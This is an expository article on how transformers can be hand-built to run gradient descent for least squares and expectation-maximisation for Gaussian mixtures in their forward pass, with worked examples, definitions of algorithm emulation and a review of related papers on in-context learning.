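# Transformers built to run iterative learning algorithms in their forward pass: gradient descent, expectation-maximisation and what the constructions show

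## Transformers, in-context learning and two iterative estimators

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of vectors and turns them, layer by layer, into new vectors of the same size. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and it has since become the standard design for large language models. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. The network's weights change only during training, not during a forward pass, yet a trained transformer can take up a new task from a handful of examples in its input. One proposed explanation is that its layers carry out a learning algorithm on those examples, with each layer or pair of layers performing one step. Several groups have supported this proposal by choosing weights by hand that make a transformer run gradient descent, which is widely used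 for regression and for training neural networks, or expectation-maximisation (EM), a common method for finding clusters in unlabelled data.

### The transformer in formulas

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) writes the input as a matrix $H = [h_1, \dots, h_N]$ with $D$ rows, where each column $h_i$ is a token. In a language model, a token begins as a learned vector that stands for a word or part of a word, whereas in a transformer constructed by hand, the designer decides what the token's coordinates hold.

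Tokens exchange information through attention. An attention layer has one or more heads, and head $m$ has three matrices $Q_m$, $K_m$ and $V_m$. Multiplying token $i$ by $Q_m$ gives its query; multiplying token $j$ by $K_m$ and $V_m$ gives that token's key and value. The inner product of query and key is a score,

$$s^{(m)}_{ij} = (Q_m h_i)^\top (K_m h_j),$$

which measures how much token $j$ matters to token $i$. A fixed rule turns the scores into weights $a^{(m)}_{ij}$, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the values to the token:

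$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{m} \sum_{j=1}^{N} a^{(m)}_{ij}\, V_m h_j .$$

Papers use different rules to turn scores into weights, and the choice of rule affects what a layer can compute. The last column of the table applies each rule to the same scores, 2, 0 and −1.

| Attention | Weight $a_{ij}$ | Non-negative? | Sum to one? | Weights for scores 2, 0, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $\exp(s_{ij}) / \sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})$ | yes | yes | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
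| Linear | $s_{ij}$ | no | no | 2, 0, −1 |
| ReLU | $\max(s_{ij}, 0)/N$ | yes | no | 0.667, 0, 0 |

Only softmax attention is guaranteed to return a true weighted average of the values. Linear attention can also subtract values, which suits an algorithm built on signed errors. The standard transformer uses the softmax, so a theorem about either of the other rules applies to a close variant of the standard network. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) drops the softmax and describes this as its only departure from the usual model. Bai and colleagues use the ReLU rule for technical convenience, and cite experiments in which ReLU transformers did as well as softmax ones on many language tasks. Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the key's dimension, to keep large scores from making the softmax's gradient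 nearly vanish. A construction can absorb that constant into $Q_m$.

The $h_i$ on the right-hand side of the update is the residual connection, so a layer adds to a token instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting stream of vectors as a communication channel between layers. Whatever one layer writes stays until another layer cancels it by adding the negative, and separate groups of coordinates can store separate quantities. Hand constructions depend on this to reserve some coordinates for a data point, some for the current estimate and some as blank working space. The contents of these coordinates at a given layer make up the token's state.

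After attention comes a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which acts on each token separately and with the same weights for all of them:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_2 \max(W_1 h_i, 0),$$

where the maximum applies to each coordinate. The MLP moves nothing between tokens. Its use in the constructions is to compute nonlinear functions of what a token already holds, such as an approximate square or logarithm, and to erase coordinates that the next layer needs blank. One attention step followed by one MLP makes a layer. The original design had six layers in its encoder, eight heads per layer and tokens of 512 coordinates, and it rescaled the tokens after every step (layer normalisation), which the formulas here omit.

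A mask determines which tokens each token can attend to. Softmax attention applies it by setting the scores of disallowed pairs to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Language models usually use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### Learning from the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made in-context learning widely known with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In-context learning is adaptation to a new task from examples in the prompt, with the model's weights fixed. Brown and colleagues put a task description, typically 10 to 100 worked examples and a new case in the prompt, then let the model continue the text. A prompt might list French words with their English translations and end with a French word alone. Because the weights do not change, any adaptation has to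 happen inside the forward pass. Brown and colleagues meant the term to stay neutral on whether the model learns the task afresh or recognises one from its training.

Language makes that question hard to study, because nobody controls which tasks the training text contained. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, therefore replaced words with numbers. Their prompt is a sequence

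$$P = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_{\text{query}}), \qquad y_i = f(x_i),$$

with a function $f$ that is new in every prompt, and the model has to output $f(x_{\text{query}})$. In the simplest case $f(x) = w^\top x$ for a random vector $w$ that the model never sees. A model $M$ learns a class of functions in context up to error $\varepsilon$ if its average loss over random prompts, $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(M(P), f(x_{\text{query}}))]$, is at most $\varepsilon$. The definition covers a trained network and a hand-built one alike, and it concerns outputs only: two models can both satisfy it while computing their answers in quite different ways. Garg and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on such prompts and found that they predicted about as well as least squares, the optimal estimator for that problem. This result prompted much of the later search for an algorithm inside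 the network.

To write a regression prompt as a token matrix one must choose a layout. Garg and colleagues give each $x_i$ and each $y_i$ a token of its own, much as words follow one another in text. Most constructions put the pair into a single token. The version of Bai and colleagues is

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_n & x_{\text{query}} \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_n & 0 \\ p_1 & \cdots & p_n & p_{n+1} \end{bmatrix},$$

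where $p_i$ contains zeros for later use, a constant 1, and a flag that equals 1 for the examples and 0 for the query. The constant lets linear maps add fixed offsets, and the flag lets attention tell labelled examples from the query. After the last layer, the prediction stands in the slot where the query's label was missing.

### Gradient descent for least squares

Suppose that the labels are roughly linear in the inputs, $y_i \approx w^\top x_i$. Least squares picks the $w$ that minimises

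$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Gradient descent starts from some guess, often $w = 0$, and moves repeatedly against the gradient:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i ,$$

with a step size (or learning rate) $\eta$. Each example contributes its current prediction error times its input, and the step adds these contributions up. Take two examples with one-dimensional inputs, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, and $\eta = 0.2$. The least-squares solution is $w = 1.6$. From $w = 0$ the first step gives $0.2 \times (2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 2)/2 = 0.8$, and the next two give 1.2 and 1.4, so the distance to the solution halves each time.

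In general, with $S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, one step multiplies the difference from a minimiser by the matrix $I - \eta S$. The iteration converges whenever $\eta$ is positive and less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $S$. It converges slowly along directions in which the inputs hardly vary, because the corresponding eigenvalues of $S$ are small. The starting point affects how long this takes, but every start leads to the same minimum value of $L$ because the loss is convex.

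### Expectation-maximisation for a Gaussian mixture

EM deals with problems in which part of the data is missing. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, gave the method its name and general form, though special cases had circulated for decades. Clustering is a natural example. In a Gaussian mixture with $K$ components, nature first picks a component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then draws a data point from a normal distribution around the centre $\mu_k$. The observer sees the point and not the choice of $k$. With unit variance in every direction, the parameters to estimate are the weights $\pi_k$ and the centres $\mu_k$, and the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

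$$\ell(\pi, \mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \phi(x_i; \mu_k),$$

where $\phi(x; \mu)$ is the normal density around $\mu$. Fixing the variance also removes a degenerate case: with free variances the likelihood can grow without bound, as a component shrinks onto a single data point.

The difficulty is circular. Anyone who knew which component produced each point could average the points of each group to get the centres, and anyone who knew the centres could work out the likely groups. EM alternates between the two. The E-step holds the current parameters fixed and computes, for each point and each component, the responsibility: the probability that this component produced this point. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to $\pi_k \exp(-|x - \mu_k|^2/2)$. Expanding the square produces a factor $\exp(-|x|^2/2)$ that is the same for every component and cancels, which leaves

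$$w_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k \exp(x^\top \mu_k - |\mu_k|^2/2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \pi_l \exp(x^\top \mu_l - |\mu_l|^2/2)} .$$

The M-step then re-estimates the parameters and counts each point towards each component in proportion to its responsibility:

$$\pi_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_k(x_i), \qquad \mu_k \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{i} w_k(x_i)\, x_i}{\sum_{i} w_k(x_i)} .$$

The new weight is the mean responsibility, and the new centre is a weighted mean of the data.

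### One iteration on four points

Suppose the data are −2, −1, 1 and 3, the starting centres are $\mu_1 = -1$ and $\mu_2 = 1$, and each weight is one half. Both centres have $|\mu_k|^2/2 = 1/2$, so this term also cancels, and the responsibility of the second centre reduces to $w_2(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-2x})$.

| Data point | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of centre 1 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
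| Responsibility of centre 2 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.998 |

The second row of responsibilities adds up to 2.0155, and a quarter of that, 0.504, is the second component's new weight. The data points multiplied by their responsibilities in that row add up to 3.7182, so the second centre moves to 3.7182/2.0155, about 1.845. The same arithmetic moves the first centre to −2.7182/1.9845, about −1.370, and gives the first component a new weight of 0.496. The centres have moved apart, towards the middles of the two groups, and the log-likelihood has risen from about −8.67 to −7.64.

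### Why the starting point matters

Dempster and colleagues proved that an EM iteration never lowers the likelihood, so that rise was bound to happen. They write the log-likelihood at the new parameters as the expected log-likelihood of the complete data, which the M-step maximises, minus a term that is largest when the parameters stay where they are. Changing the parameters therefore cannot increase the subtracted term. The M-step only has to improve the expected log-likelihood, so variants can take a gradient step instead of maximising it exactly.

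EM can still converge slowly. Meng (2006) explains in the encyclopedia entry *EM Algorithm* that the rate depends on the fraction of information that is missing. In the numerical example that opens the 1977 paper, each iteration cuts the remaining error to about 13 per cent of its previous value, and the estimate settles to roughly eight decimal places after eight iterations. But EM tends to make its largest gains in the first few iterations and may then approach its limit slowly. This matters for a network with a fixed number of layers, which can run only a limited number of iterations.

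EM is also not guaranteed to reach the highest likelihood. The simplest failure occurs when both centres start at the same place. In the four-point example, every point then has the same responsibilities, both centres move to the overall mean of 0.25, and no further iteration separates them. This is a saddle point, and almost any small displacement escapes it. Poor local maxima are worse, because EM returns to them after a small displacement. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that they exist for three or more components, even with equal weights, well-separated centres and unlimited data. For example, two true centres may be fairly close together and a third far away. If one fitted centre sits between the close pair while the other two share the distant cluster, moving any of them a little lowers the likelihood, so EM stays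 there.

Such traps can be common. Jin and colleagues analysed the common practice of drawing the initial centres at random from the data. They constructed mixtures of $M$ components on which EM, started this way, ends at a bad solution with probability at least $1 - e^{-cM}$, for some constant $c > 0$. Textbooks such as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) advise either running EM from several different starts and keeping the result with the highest likelihood, or starting from the result of a simpler clustering method. On the mixtures that Jin and colleagues constructed, the number of random restarts needed to avoid a bad solution grows exponentially with $M$.

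Another way to avoid the problem is to fit more components than the data contain. *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) proves that EM with gradient steps, given enough surplus components, recovers well-separated mixtures from a random start with high probability. However, the surplus slows convergence. According to *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026), it changes the shape of the likelihood near the solution, and standard gradient methods no longer reduce the error there by a constant factor per step. A transformer that reproduces ordinary EM still has the original problem and needs some way to get its starting centres.

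### What attention and EM have in common

The E-step exponentiates the scores $\log \pi_k + x^\top \mu_k - |\mu_k|^2/2$ and divides the results by their total, which is a softmax over the components. The M-step averages the data with weights that also sum to one. For the second centre in the example, these weights are 0.009, 0.059, 0.437 and 0.495, which are the responsibilities divided by their sum, 2.0155. EM therefore needs normalised weights, which a softmax produces, and weighted averages, which attention computes. Chen, Wu and Fang (2025) base their transformer for Gaussian mixtures on this match in *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms*.

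## What it means for a forward pass to implement an algorithm

Attention and EM both use softmax weights and weighted averages, but so do many other computations, so this similarity alone does not show that a transformer runs EM. To show that a network runs an algorithm, one must identify where the tokens store the algorithm's quantities and check that the layers update them as the algorithm would.

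### A definition of emulation

An iterative algorithm has some data $D$ and a state $s$ that it updates. For EM on a Gaussian mixture, the state consists of the current weights and centres. Write $A(s, D)$ for the state after one step. To perform this step in a transformer, an encoding $E$ writes the data and the state into a token matrix, a block $B$ of one or more layers transforms the matrix, and a decoding $R$ reads a state out of the result. The block emulates the step on a class $C$ of inputs if

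$$R\big(B(E(D, s))\big) = A(s, D) \quad \text{for every } (D, s) \in C .$$

To run several steps in a row, the block must also leave the tokens in a form that the next block can use. The simplest way to ensure this is to require $B(E(D,s)) = E(D, A(s,D))$. The block then keeps the data in place, replaces the old state with the new one, and clears the working space. A stack of $L$ such blocks carries out $L$ steps, with decoding only at the end.

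*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) contains a literal example. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The library sets a transformer's weights directly from such a table, without training, so that one forward pass performs exactly one step of the machine. Attention looks up what the machine wrote earlier and what the tape held at the start, while the feed-forward layers apply the rules. The same step can be built in more than one way, since one version uses four layers and another uses only one.

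The tokens need not store the algorithm's state in its textbook form. In the regression construction of von Oswald and colleagues, no token holds the parameter vector $w$. Instead, each layer subtracts from each label the change that updating $w$ would make to that token's prediction. The final prediction is the value in the query's label slot with its sign flipped.

Many constructions meet the condition only up to an error $\varepsilon$ per step. What becomes of these errors depends on the algorithm. Suppose that one step takes any two states to states at most $\beta$ times as far apart. After $L$ blocks, the network's state then differs from the algorithm's by at most

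$$\varepsilon\,(1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{L-1}) .$$

If $\beta$ is less than 1, the total error stays below $\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$ however deep the network is. If $\beta = 2$, an error of $\varepsilon$ per step can grow to $1023\,\varepsilon$ after ten steps. A small error per layer therefore guarantees a small total error at any depth only if the algorithm brings nearby states closer together.

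### Why the encoding and decoding must be simple

Without limits on $R$, every network that preserves its input would "emulate" every algorithm under this definition. The layers could do nothing, and the decoding could recover $D$ and $s$ from the tokens and then compute $A(s, D)$ by itself.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of this for causal abstraction, a common framework for matching trained networks to algorithms. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would after the corresponding swap. This requires an alignment map specifying which part of the network's state stands for which variable of the algorithm. If the map can be any invertible function of a layer's state, any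 network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input.

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues covers only networks that solve the task, but their experiments also included networks that don't. They tested whether language models of 31 to 410 million parameters matched an algorithm for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. They describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that it works on new inputs.

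Hand constructions mostly avoid this problem because the designer fixes the encoding in advance. In the proof of Chen and colleagues, for instance, the decoding only picks entries out of the final token matrix. The problem is more serious for claims about trained networks, where the researcher looks for the encoding after training. A sensible rule is that the encoding and decoding must be the same for all inputs and must take much less computation than a step of the algorithm.

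### What a claim has to specify

Two theorems may both promise "a transformer that runs an iterative algorithm" and differ in almost every other respect.

| | von Oswald and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Gradient descent for least squares | EM for a Gaussian mixture |
| Match | Exact | Approximate; a smaller error needs wider MLPs |
| Inputs | Any $N$ labelled examples, for a fixed $N$ | Large samples from well-separated mixtures, up to a maximum dimension and number of components |
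| Attention | Linear, one head, no MLP | Softmax, a bounded number of heads, with MLPs |
| Supplied in the tokens | Inputs and labels | Data, starting weights and centres, the centres' squared lengths, and tags that number the components |
| Layers | One per step | Two per iteration, plus two |

The theorem of Chen and colleagues applies only to a restricted class of inputs. It assumes that the true centres lie at least $C\sqrt{\log(\rho K)}$ apart, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest component weight and $C$ is at least 128. For two equally weighted clusters of unit variance, this means a separation of at least about 107 standard deviations. Each starting centre must also lie within a sixteenth of the smallest separation from the corresponding true centre. These conditions ensure that EM converges, and the network does not need them to compute an EM step. But the theorem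 as stated covers only problems that are easy for EM, and excludes the local maxima that cause difficulty in practice.

The inequality in this theorem also measures something other than emulation. It bounds the distance between the network's output and the true parameters of the mixture by

$$a\beta^L + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\beta},$$

where $a$ bounds the error after the first iteration, $\beta < 1$ is the rate at which EM converges, and $\epsilon$ combines the sampling error with the network's own inaccuracy. A network that found the parameters by some other method could satisfy the same inequality. What ties the result to EM is the construction inside the proof, whose layers compute responsibilities and weighted means. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is about an algorithm or only about its answers has to look there.

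### Existence, training and use

Even a flawless construction shows only that suitable weights exist. It does not show that training finds them, or that a particular trained model uses them on a particular kind of prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues separate existence from training in their section headings, where they write that linear attention "can" emulate gradient descent and that trained transformers "do" mimic it. They needed experiments to support the claim about trained transformers. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks and found that its weights matched the construction after correcting for a rescaling that leaves the output unchanged.

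Chen and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist and state that they do not explore the dynamics of training. They also train transformers on Gaussian mixtures, but those networks receive only the data and a learned vector that represents the number of components. The network in the theorem also receives starting centres. Because of this difference in input, the trained networks cannot simply have learned the theorem's weights.

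Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. The weaker is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger is that this equivalence is present in any transformer pretrained on natural data, for any well-defined task. They argue that the hand constructions, and the experiments with networks trained specifically on regression prompts, bear on the weaker hypothesis but lend little support to the stronger one.

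Their definition of equivalence compares outputs. Let $M_\Theta$ be the model with weights $\Theta$, and let $\Theta_S$ be the weights after an optimiser has trained the model on the examples $S_1, \dots, S_N$. The optimiser is equivalent to in-context learning if, for all examples of the task and all queries $x$,

$$M_{\Theta}(S_1, \dots, S_N, x) = M_{\Theta_S}(x) .$$

This test ignores intermediate states, so passing it would not establish that a model emulates an algorithm, but failing it can still rule the algorithm out. For example, gradient descent on the average loss over all examples gives the same result regardless of their order, so a model whose answers depend on the order cannot be exactly equivalent to it. Order dependence does not rule out an approximate version or a variant that weights examples by position.

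Shen and colleagues also object to the constructed weights. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA, Meta's open language model, the query and key matrices of the regression construction would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, unlike those of the real model. This is weak evidence on its own, because rotating the token coordinates and the weight matrices together would fill in the zeros without changing the computation. A more serious objection is that the construction builds the factor $\eta/N$ into its weights, which ties them to a prompt with exactly $N$ examples. An attention rule that divides by the number of tokens removes that dependence but changes the construction.

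### Readings of ordinary attention as EM

In a construction, researchers choose an algorithm and then look for transformer weights that implement it. Other work interprets what an ordinary transformer already does as expectation-maximisation (EM). For such an interpretation to be the same kind of claim, it would have to specify the quantity the network estimates, the successive estimates, and the likelihood that the iterations increase.

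The most sweeping example is Fu (2026), *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models*, which treats every transformer layer as one iteration of hard EM, a variant whose E-step picks a single best value for the hidden variables instead of computing probabilities. Fu begins with a network of hidden variables, one per token, that send each other messages about their likely values (belief propagation). Approximating each message by a bell-shaped curve with the same width in all directions makes a token's best value a weighted average of the values its neighbours propose. Fu then identifies the weights with the exponentials in softmax attention, and the proposed values with its value vectors. The approximation produces the weighted average, but Fu takes the exponentials of query-key products from attention rather than deriving them from belief propagation.

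The M-step is where the reading runs into trouble. Fu writes the weights of layer $l+1$ as the maximiser

$$\theta^{(l+1)} = \arg\max_\theta \log p(y, z^{(l)} \mid x; \theta),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the label and $z^{(l)}$ the output of layer $l$. But a trained transformer has the same weights for every prompt, so they cannot be the maximiser for each one. The objective also contains the label, which is available in training but not when the model has to predict it. Fu does draw the conclusion that parameters ought to depend on the input, and points out that attention weights do. Nobody has shown, however, that these attention weights maximise the objective.

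The reading thus includes only an outline of a likelihood, without a specified model, and has a sequence of layer weights in place of estimates. Fu's experiments group the final token vectors of pretrained models into trees and compare new types of layer on a classification task, but neither tracks an estimate from layer to layer. Fu leaves the question of whether the objective rises with depth to future work.

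A more modest and more defensible reading treats attention as inference about which key each query connects to. *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference* (Singh and Buckley, 2023) assumes that each query connects to exactly one key, that all keys are equally likely beforehand, and that the score of a query-key pair is the log-weight of the connection between them. By Bayes' rule, the softmax of the scores is then exactly the probability of each connection, and the output of attention is exactly the expected value over the possible connections. A Gaussian mixture is a special case. If the keys are centres of equal length and the components have equal weights, the attention weights are the responsibilities of the E-step.

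But an ordinary attention layer computes this expectation only once, and the value function can be learned freely in training. There is a probabilistic model, but the layer doesn't re-estimate any parameters, so it performs at best an E-step without an M-step. There is also no reason for a likelihood to rise from one layer to the next.

Singh and Buckley also analyse mechanisms that iterate, such as slot attention, which was designed to find objects in images and repeatedly updates a few vectors called slots. Its softmax runs over the slots, so they compete for each piece of the input as mixture components compete for a data point. In Singh and Buckley's simplified form, each update lowers a stated objective, the free energy, unless the slots are already at a stationary point. This version has estimates, iterates and an objective, but it is not EM for a Gaussian mixture, because its update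 sums the inputs weighted by their responsibilities without dividing by the total responsibility. On the four-point example, with identity matrices for the projections, this update would move the second slot from 1 to 3.718, whereas EM moves the second centre to 1.845.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, find EM-like behaviour in training. They calculate how a training step changes an attention layer and obtain, for the value vector $v_j$,

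$$\Delta v_j = -\eta \sum_i a_{ij}\, u_i ,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ and $u_i$ is the error signal that reaches token $i$ from the loss. Attention weights act here like responsibilities, and each value vector moves to serve the tokens that rely on it most. In small experiments, a training schedule with larger steps for the values reached a low loss faster than ordinary training. Agarwal and colleagues present this as an analogy. They have no likelihood for the values and no guarantee of steady improvement, and the value vectors move towards lower error rather than towards an average of data. Since the whole process unfolds over many training steps, it also leaves open what the finished network computes in a forward pass.

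### When an EM step is a gradient step

The resemblance between training and EM rests partly on an exact identity. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) starts from an objective of the form $\log \sum_j \exp(-d_j)$, where $d_j$ is the distance to component $j$. The derivative with respect to $d_j$ is the negative responsibility of that component. This is an old result, known as Fisher's identity, which the paper applies to neural network training.

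Applied to a Gaussian mixture, the same identity shows how closely EM and gradient ascent are related. For a data point $x$, set $d_k = |x - \mu_k|^2/2 - \log \pi_k$. The log-likelihood is then a sum of such objectives, up to a constant, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu_k} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_k(x_i)\,(x_i - \mu_k) .$$

Write $N_k = \sum_i w_k(x_i)$ for the total responsibility of component $k$. The M-step sets the new centre to $\sum_i w_k(x_i)\,x_i / N_k$, and subtracting the old centre from this leaves

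$$\mu_k^{\text{new}} - \mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu_k} .$$

An EM step for the centres is therefore a gradient ascent step on the log-likelihood with step size $1/N_k$. In the four-point example, the gradient for the second centre is $3.718 - 2.016 \times 1$, or about 1.703. Dividing this by 2.016 gives 0.845, which moves the centre from 1 to 1.845. For the first centre, the gradient is −0.734. Dividing this by 1.984 gives −0.370, which moves the centre from −1 to −1.370. Both new centres match the direct calculation.

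In *On Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures*, Xu and Jordan (1995) proved this for all the parameters of a mixture, including the component weights and free covariances. Each EM step equals the gradient multiplied by a matrix that changes from one iteration to the next. For the component weights $\pi$, the matrix is $(\mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top)/n$, which keeps their sum at one. In the example, the gradient with respect to the two weights is 3.969 and 4.031. Multiplying it by the matrix gives changes of −0.004 and 0.004, so the new weights are 0.496 and 0.504.

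Optimisation researchers call such a matrix a preconditioner. It rescales the gradient but, in this case, never turns the step downhill. Newton's method also multiplies the gradient by a matrix, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, but can diverge when that matrix is nearly singular. EM needs no second derivatives or step size, and it automatically keeps the weights positive. Xu and Jordan describe EM as a special form of quasi-Newton method, a family that replaces Newton's matrix with one that takes less computation.

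Kunstner, Kumar and Schmidt (2020), in *Homeomorphic-Invariance of EM*, arrived at another equivalence. A step of gradient descent on a loss $\mathcal{L}$ from $\theta$ minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus a penalty for moving away, $|\phi - \theta|^2/(2\eta)$. Mirror descent allows other penalties. Kunstner and colleagues take $\mathcal{L}$ to be the negative log-likelihood and show that the M-step minimises

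$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \langle \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta), \phi - \theta \rangle + \mathrm{KL}\big[p(x, z \mid \theta)\,\|\,p(x, z \mid \phi)\big] .$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the joint distribution of the data $x$ and hidden choices $z$ differs between the old and new parameters. EM is thus mirror descent with step size 1. This result holds for exponential families, a broad class of models that includes Gaussian mixtures, when they are written in their natural parameters. For the unit-variance mixture, these are the centres $\mu_k$ and $\log \pi_k - |\mu_k|^2/2$, both of which also appear in the E-step's softmax scores.

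Because the penalty compares distributions rather than parameter values, EM takes the same steps under any continuous and invertible change of parameters, whereas gradient descent's steps depend on the parameters chosen. The two methods can differ widely in practice. On measurements of the Old Faithful geyser, Kunstner and colleagues found a wide gap between them, even after searching for the best constant step size for gradient descent.

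They also use the fact that the M-step's objective has the same gradient as the log-likelihood at the current parameters. Gradient EM with one gradient step after each E-step is therefore ordinary gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. The two differ only when the M-step takes several gradient steps with the same responsibilities, which are out of date after the first step.

### What "it runs EM, not gradient descent" can mean

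An EM update of the centres is a rescaled gradient, so the statement cannot mean that a network computes no gradients. Sometimes it means that the objectives differ. A network that fits labels by least squares and one that fits clusters by maximum likelihood solve different problems, and this difference has little to do with the optimisation method.

For a single likelihood, a network running EM differs from one running gradient ascent only in how it scales its steps, and this may be hard to see. In the four-point example, the two components have almost the same total responsibility, so EM's step sizes are 0.504 and 0.496. Gradient ascent with a fixed step of 0.5 moves the centres to −1.367 and 1.851, against −1.370 and 1.845 under EM. A network with an error of 0.01 per step would count as an emulation of both. Both methods stop only where the gradient is zero, so behavioural tests that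 compare final answers will often miss the difference.

EM and gradient ascent behave differently when clusters are unequal in size. Suppose one cluster has 95 points and another, far away, has 5, and the starting centres already divide the points correctly. EM moves each centre to the mean of its cluster in one step. Gradient ascent with a common fixed step size must keep that step below 2/95, or the larger cluster's centre will overshoot by more each time. The smaller cluster's centre then covers at most about 10.5 per cent of its remaining distance per step. A network runs EM in this narrower sense only if it divides by the total responsibility of each component, and the estimates after the first few layers would show whether it does.

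## Gradient descent carried out by attention layers

Claims that a transformer emulates an algorithm are easiest to check for gradient descent on least squares, because a single linear attention layer can perform one step exactly without an MLP. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the layer does this by changing the labels.

### Updating the labels instead of the weights

Suppose a gradient step moves the weights from $w$ to $w + \Delta w$. The error on example $i$ is then

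$$(w + \Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i = w^\top x_i - (y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i).$$

The right-hand side is the error that the old weights would make on a changed label. Subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from every label therefore has the same effect on the errors as updating the weights. For a step from $w = 0$, the amount to subtract at any input $x_j$ is

$$\Delta w^\top x_j = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \, (x_i^\top x_j).$$

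This is a sum over tokens of a label times an inner product of inputs, which linear attention can compute. If each token is $h_j = (x_j, y_j)$, the following matrices do it:

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n} I .$$

The query and key matrices pick out the inputs, so the score of a pair is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix picks out the label and flips its sign. The projection matrix $P$ multiplies the head's output by the step size, a job that one could equally give to the value matrix. The layer leaves $x_j$ alone and changes the label slot to

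$$y_j - \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \, (x_i^\top x_j).$$

A mask limits the sum to the labelled examples, but the query token goes through the same update. Its label slot starts at 0 and afterwards holds $-\Delta w^\top x_{\text{query}}$, the new prediction with its sign flipped.

After the first layer, each label slot contains the residual $r_j = y_j - w_1^\top x_j$, the part of the label that the current weights $w_1$ do not predict. The gradient of the loss at $w_1$ is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i x_i$, so it depends on $w_1$ only through the residuals. A second layer with the same matrices therefore takes the second gradient step exactly, and each further layer takes another. The tokens carry the residuals as the algorithm's state and never contain the regression weights.

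### Two steps on two examples

Take the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, which lie on the line $y = 2x$, and a query at $x = 3$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $n = 2$, the projection multiplies by $\eta/n = 0.05$.

In the first layer, the query's scores with the two examples are $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. The values are −2 and −4, so the head outputs $3 \times (-2) + 6 \times (-4) = -30$, which the projection multiplies by 0.05 to give −1.5. The first example's scores are 1 and 2, so its label changes by $0.05 \times (-2 - 8) = -0.5$, from 2 to 1.5. In the second layer, the values are the negatives of the new residuals, −1.5 and −3.

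| | Label slot at $x=1$ | Label slot at $x=2$ | Label slot of the query, $x=3$ | Weight under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 1.125 | 2.25 | −2.625 | 0.875 |

The weights in the last column come from running gradient descent separately. The network does not store them, but its predictions at $x = 3$, which are 1.5 after the first layer and 2.625 after the second, are three times those weights. Each step multiplies the residuals by 0.75, so the prediction is still far from the correct value of 6 after two layers.

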